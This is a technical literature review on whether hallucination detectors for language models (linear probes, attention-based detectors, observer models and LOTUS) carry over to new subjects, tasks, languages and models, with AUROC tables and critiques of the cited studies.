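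Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues found that a prompted judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had an F1 score of 0.62 on RAGTruth and 0.69 on TRIVIA+. ReDeEP, a detector that uses a model's attention, scored up to 0.63 on RAGTruth and 0.54 on TRIVIA+. It also failed to process 14% to 22% of the TRIVIA+ answers because their passages were too long. But the judge is a much larger model, and the comparison does not cover questions without a passage, where a judge might make the same factual error it is supposed to catch.

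### Dimension, topology and curvature

Hussain and Kantarcioglu did not test local intrinsic dimension, persistent homology or curvature, and neither did Li, Ma and Wang or Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues. The evidence for these scores comes from separate experiments, covered in earlier sections, whose results are not directly comparable because they controlled for different things.

Li, Ma and Wang's design would suit all three scores. The tested model would write several answers to each question, and people would label a sample of them to check the automatic grader. The baseline would combine length, wording, token probability and semantic entropy with a linear probe, and researchers would report the gain from adding each geometric score. To measure confabulation specifically, they would also need to report that gain separately for wrong answers that change when the question is repeated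 and for those that stay the same.

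## Do the signals carry over to new subjects, datasets and models?

A detector that works on one test set can fail on another in different ways, which need different fixes. Suppose a detector scores right answers to trivia questions at 1 and 2 and wrong answers at 3 and 4, so a cut-off of 2.5 separates them. On legal questions, it scores right answers at 6 and 7 and wrong answers at 8 and 9. The old cut-off flags every legal answer, but the AUROC is still 1 because every wrong answer scores higher than every right one. A few labelled legal answers would be enough to reset the cut-off to 7.5. Yeats and colleagues used altered copies to correct this kind of shift between subjects.

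If the right and wrong legal answers are instead mixed between 6 and 9, no cut-off can separate them. The ranking can also reverse, with wrong answers at 6 and 7 and right ones at 8 and 9. Moving the cut-off would not fix this, and someone without labels would trust the wrong answers. An AUROC measured within the new dataset distinguishes these three cases, while accuracy falls in all of them.

### New subjects

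Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested whether a detector carries over between six subjects: trivia, law, finance, school science, moral judgement and faults in computer code. The detector is a linear probe on the activity of feed-forward neurons, fitted to use only a few of them. For each of five models with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters, they trained one probe per subject and tested it on all six. The average AUROC was 0.783 on a probe's own subject and 0.563 on the others.

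A misplaced cut-off can't explain that drop, but the form of the answer changed along with the subject. The answer to each trivia question is a fact, while the answer to each finance question is the sentiment of a phrase. The choice of neurons was also unstable. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained a probe on the same data with a different random seed, on average only 47% of the neurons chosen in either run were chosen in both.

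Probes seem to transfer better when the form of the task stays the same. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) trained similar probes on each of three question-answering datasets, using Gemma 3 4B, and tested them on the other two. All six transfers beat chance, even those between biomedical questions and Google searches, whose probes shared no neurons.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with prepared statements covering five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind also worked well on the other four. The probes failed, with AUROCs of about 0.55, when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user. But a single probe trained on all the datasets worked on all of them, so the hidden states contain a shared direction that training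 on one dataset can miss.

Lee and colleagues are less hopeful that the signals carry over. They found that the direction from right to wrong answers in one dataset was nearly perpendicular to the direction in another, with a cosine of about 0.12. They suggest that different kinds of hallucination have different geometry.

A plain cosine may understate the agreement, though, because it gives full weight to directions in which hidden states barely vary. Ying and colleagues correct for this with the covariance matrix Σ of the test data:

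cos(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

Suppose two probes have weights (1, 10) and (1, −10). Their plain cosine is −0.98, so they look like opposites. But if the hidden states have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second, the cosine weighted by those variances is 99/101 = 0.98, and the probes rank answers almost identically. In tests by Ying and colleagues, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer scores, while the plain cosine explained 56%. The weighted cosine can't predict how well a probe will transfer to an unlabelled dataset, because computing it requires a second probe trained on that dataset.

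A probe that separates true from false statements on one dataset can rank them almost exactly backwards on another. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements, where they were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. On negated versions of such statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had AUROCs near 0, which means they ranked almost every true statement below the false ones. The reversal disappeared in the middle layers. A researcher who chose a layer by its score on the original statements would have had no reason to avoid layers 4 to 10.

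### New tasks

The most pessimistic study is by Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*. They compared five detectors that use a model's internals:

- ReDeEP combines the attention that copying heads pay to the supplied text with the size of the changes made by the feed-forward parts.
- SAPLMA is Azaria and Mitchell's small neural network.
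- A linear probe and a random forest each use the last token's hidden state.
- A further probe uses the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features, most of them zero.

The main dataset was RAGTruth, whose three tasks are answering questions from passages, summarising news, and describing businesses from structured records. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of the descriptions, 52% of the answers and 46% of the summaries, so just flagging every description gives a fairly high AUROC when the tasks are pooled. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B.

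| Detector | Questions | Descriptions | Summaries | All three pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| SAPLMA | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Linear probe | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Random forest | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Sparse autoencoder probe | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Flag every description | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Yeats and colleagues had equal numbers of right and wrong replies in each subject, and pooling the subjects hid the signal. Here the error rates differ by task, so pooling the tasks inflates the scores. Within each task, the linear probe beat ReDeEP and SAPLMA. The ranking changed with other models, and SAPLMA did best on Mistral-7B, so elaborate detectors were not clearly better than simple ones.

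Dubanowska and colleagues then tested the detectors on new data. With Llama-3-8B, ReDeEP had an AUROC of 0.62 on Dolly, another set of answers based on supplied texts, when its settings were tuned on Dolly, and 0.50 when they were tuned on RAGTruth. The settings affect the score itself, so a new cut-off would not help. The published recall is consistent with a test set containing as few as 38 hallucinated answers. In that case, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.06, and chance may account for part of the drop. On RAGTruth, ReDeEP's AUROC fell only from 0.75 to 0.72 with the settings from Dolly, but that figure combines several tasks and could stay high if the detector distinguishes between them.

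Dubanowska and colleagues also moved detectors from RAGTruth to SQuAD, where the models again answered from passages. With Llama-2-7B, all five detectors scored between 0.48 and 0.55. They conclude that the detectors respond to dataset-specific clues and that none generalises.

The numbers support a narrower conclusion. ReDeEP's AUROC on SQuAD was near chance (0.516) in both the ordinary test and the transfer test, so there was almost no signal to lose. The linear probe's AUROC did drop, from 0.69 when trained on SQuAD to 0.51 when trained on RAGTruth. But its published AUROCs nearly always equal its published recall averaged over the two classes, as they would if they were computed from yes-or-no verdicts instead of scores. An AUROC computed that way depends on the cut-off, and the probe's low F1 score on SQuAD suggests that it put most answers in one class, which a misplaced cut-off would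 cause. Some of its signal may therefore have survived. SAPLMA's AUROCs do seem to come from scores, and it reached only 0.55.

*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) also found that neither its own method nor a linear probe carried over reliably when trained on two datasets and tested on a third.

### Training on many datasets

A probe trained on one dataset might fail on others because it relies on accidental clues in that dataset. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, tried to prevent this by training on more varied data. A linear probe trained only on TruthfulQA was 82% accurate there and 54% accurate on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. They then trained probes on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task and tested them on the same eight datasets, which cover three other kinds.

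With Llama-2-7B, the logistic regression probe reached 69% and the difference-of-averages probe reached 70%, compared with 65% for asking the model whether the answer was correct. The better probe reached 77% with Mistral-7B. The variety of datasets mattered more than the number of examples, since 10 examples from each dataset did about as well as 800.

These figures are accuracies, so the fall to 54% could come from a misplaced cut-off, a lost signal or both. Most of the wrong answers also came from other sources, including GPT-4, which wrote them for many open-ended questions. A probe could therefore learn to detect GPT-4's style and still detect it in a new dataset. Style is less likely to explain the results on multiple-choice tests, where the difference-of-averages probe reached 83% on science questions but only 60% on one of the sentence-completion sets.

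A small test by Lee and colleagues shows how much the source of the answers can matter. A probe on Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.943 on TruthfulQA's ready-made answers. They also applied the direction from right to wrong in those answers to 817 answers that the model had written itself, and the AUROC was 0.477, no better than chance. The corresponding direction in the model's own answers was almost perpendicular to the original. They tested only this one direction, on one model, but the result suggests that transfer between sets of ready-made answers is weak evidence that a probe will detect confabulation.

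### One model reading another model's text

In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) take hidden states from a second model, the observer, instead of the model that wrote the answer. They give the observer the supplied text, the question and the finished response, and it generates no text. They average its middle-layer hidden states over the response's tokens, compress the result to 512 numbers and apply a linear probe trained on 15,090 labelled RAGTruth responses.

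With four observer models of 3 billion to 14 billion parameters, the AUROC on new responses was between 0.879 and 0.894. Within single tasks it was lower, from 0.77 to 0.88, but still far above the figures that Dubanowska and colleagues report. The choice of token may be one reason for the gap. In a comparison on 5,000 training responses, averaging over the response gave an AUROC at least 0.07 higher than using its second-last token.

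All six models that wrote the responses also supplied training data. When Rathmayr and colleagues retrained the probe without one of them, its score fell by at most about 0.02. Changing the task lowered scores more. Probes trained to predict whether answers given without a passage were right scored only 0.64 to 0.72 on RAGTruth. Those probes also lacked the compression step, but most of the gap remained after adjusting for that.

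The probes trained on RAGTruth scored 0.84 to 0.94 on HaluEval's questions, 0.68 to 0.80 on its dialogues and 0.64 to 0.70 on its summaries, without further training. The question scores are the highest but the least convincing, because length alone nearly separates HaluEval's right answers from its wrong ones, and hallucinated responses tend to be longer in RAGTruth too.

A probe can rank new responses well but still score poorly at its standard cut-off. On responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, only about 10% of which contained hallucinations, the largest observer's probe had AUROCs above 0.8 but an F1 score of only about 0.40 at that cut-off. The low F1 score is partly unavoidable when errors are rare, and Rathmayr and colleagues advise users with a different error rate to set their own cut-off.

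The observer's hidden states depend only on the text, so they can't record whether the writer was uncertain. This method can show that a response departs from its source, but not that the writer would have answered differently if asked again.

### New languages

In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026), four models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters answered factual questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. On questions about capitals, the models' average accuracy fell from 77% in English to about 26% in Urdu. Detection declined much less. A small neural network trained on attention outputs in each language to detect hallucinations had an average AUROC of about 0.80 in English and 0.70 in Urdu.

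The table shows what happened to that detector when the training language changed.

| Tested on | Trained on the same language | Trained on English only | Trained on all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Hindi | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Bengali | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Urdu | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

The signal exists in all five languages, but a detector trained on English mostly misses it in the others. Resetting the cut-off would not help, because the results are AUROCs, which don't depend on a cut-off. Training on all five languages nearly closed the gap, but it used about 2,000 labelled answers per language, far more than choosing a new cut-off would need.

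### Moving a detector to another model

A linear probe's weights may not work on another model, because the same position in a hidden state can represent different things in different models. In *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs* (2024), a detector trained on Goat-7B did much worse on Llama-2-7B's hidden states than one trained on Llama-2-7B. Even with the same model, Rathmayr and colleagues saw AUROC fall by 0.02 to 0.16 when they accidentally loaded an observer at a different numerical precision.

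*LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* introduces LOTUS, a method that can move between models:

1. At nine middle layers, record the maximum and the high and low quantiles of each hidden-state number over the answer's tokens, along with quantiles of its change from layer to layer.
2. Arrange each kind of summary in a matrix X, with one row per layer, and compress it to G = AᵀXB. The columns of A and B are the main directions of variation across layers and across hidden-state numbers, and finding them requires no labels.
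3. Join the compressed matrices into 896 numbers and train a random forest on labelled answers.
4. To use the detector on a second model, fit a linear map from that model's 896 numbers to the first model's, using paired responses without labels.

The researchers tested transfer in both directions between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives AUROCs.

| Transfer and question set | Trained on the new model | Moved with the map | Moved without it |
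|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen to Llama, TruthfulQA | 0.892 | 0.874 | 0.637 |
| Qwen to Llama, TyDiQA | 0.825 | 0.773 | 0.488 |
| Llama to Qwen, TruthfulQA | 0.878 | 0.829 | 0.581 |
| Llama to Qwen, TyDiQA | 0.878 | 0.818 | 0.444 |

In the TyDiQA tests, the signal seems to have vanished without the map, a change of coordinates that needs no labels, but applying the map restored most of it. The transferred detector also distinguished right from wrong answers to the same question, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.85, so it did more than recognise hard questions. However, every test used the same question set, and the labels came from automatic comparison with reference answers.

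### Do label-free scores carry over better?

The table below lists results for detectors that need labels for training or tuning. The second-to-last column gives the score on the original data, except for SQuAD, Dolly and Urdu, where it gives the score after training or tuning on the new data. Percentages are accuracies, and the other scores are AUROCs.

| Study | Change | Without the change | With the change |
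|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | TruthfulQA to eight other datasets | 82% | 54% |
| Vaddi and Vaddi | One subject to another | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Dubanowska and colleagues, linear probe | RAGTruth to SQuAD | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Dubanowska and colleagues, ReDeEP | RAGTruth to Dolly | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Rathmayr and colleagues | RAGTruth summaries to HaluEval summaries | 0.77–0.84 | 0.64–0.70 |
| Datta and colleagues | English to Urdu | 0.70 | 0.52 |

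Label-free geometric scores, such as measures of spread and dimension, could in principle work on a new model without a map like the one LOTUS uses. They have no weights tied to particular positions in the hidden state, and reordering the numbers in every hidden state in the same way doesn't change the distances between states. Yin and colleagues argue that their score generalises, because its performance fell by only about 0.01 when they took neighbours from another question set.

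However, that result comes from Llama-2, and the same score performed close to chance on newer models. Two other scores, conductance and CoE-R, changed direction from one test to another, and a user without labels could not detect the change.

The LOTUS experiments allow a rough comparison between EigenScore, which needs no labels, and a detector trained on one model and tested on another. EigenScore had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.71 across two models and four question sets. In the four model and question set pairings used for the transfer tests, it scored 0.48 to 0.63, while the trained detector scored 0.77 to 0.87. The detector was trained on labelled answers from the same question set, so these results show only that a label-free score does not necessarily beat a trained detector when the model changes.

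Ratios published by Datta and colleagues imply that semantic entropy's AUROC on questions about capitals changed by about 12 points between English and Urdu. The detector trained only on English lost about 28 points. Semantic entropy is not a geometric score, but the comparison suggests that a score that needs no training can lose less when moved to a new setting, even if it starts lower.

The LOTUS paper also found that groups of right and wrong answers differ in shape. With Qwen2.5-7B on TyDiQA, the hidden states of wrong answers had about twice the effective rank of those of an equal number of right answers. The ratio was still at least 1.5 when each question supplied one answer of each kind, so question difficulty can't explain the whole difference. The ratio was largest in the embeddings, before the first layer, but a classifier detected errors better in the middle layers, with an average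 AUROC of 0.87 compared with 0.77 in the embeddings.

### Which models have researchers tested?

Nearly all of these experiments use open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and many use models with 7 billion or 8 billion. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested models with up to 72 billion, but LOTUS, the only method here designed to transfer between models, has results for only two models of similar size.

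Lee and colleagues tested 25 models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. The AUROC of their probes rose with size, from 0.86–0.91 for the smallest models to about 0.98 for the largest. This rise may not mean that detection gets easier as models improve, because the tests used ready-made answers, and the direction learned from such answers failed on one model's own writing. Lee and colleagues say they have not verified their findings on models with more than 400 billion parameters.

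An observer model can check text from closed models, whose hidden states are usually unavailable, but Rathmayr and colleagues tested only responses from models released in 2023. The probe on their largest observer was least accurate for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.82, compared with 0.84 to 0.92 for the four open models. The difference is uncertain because GPT-4 produced only 42 hallucinated responses in the test, but it gives no reason to assume that stronger models' errors are easier to find.
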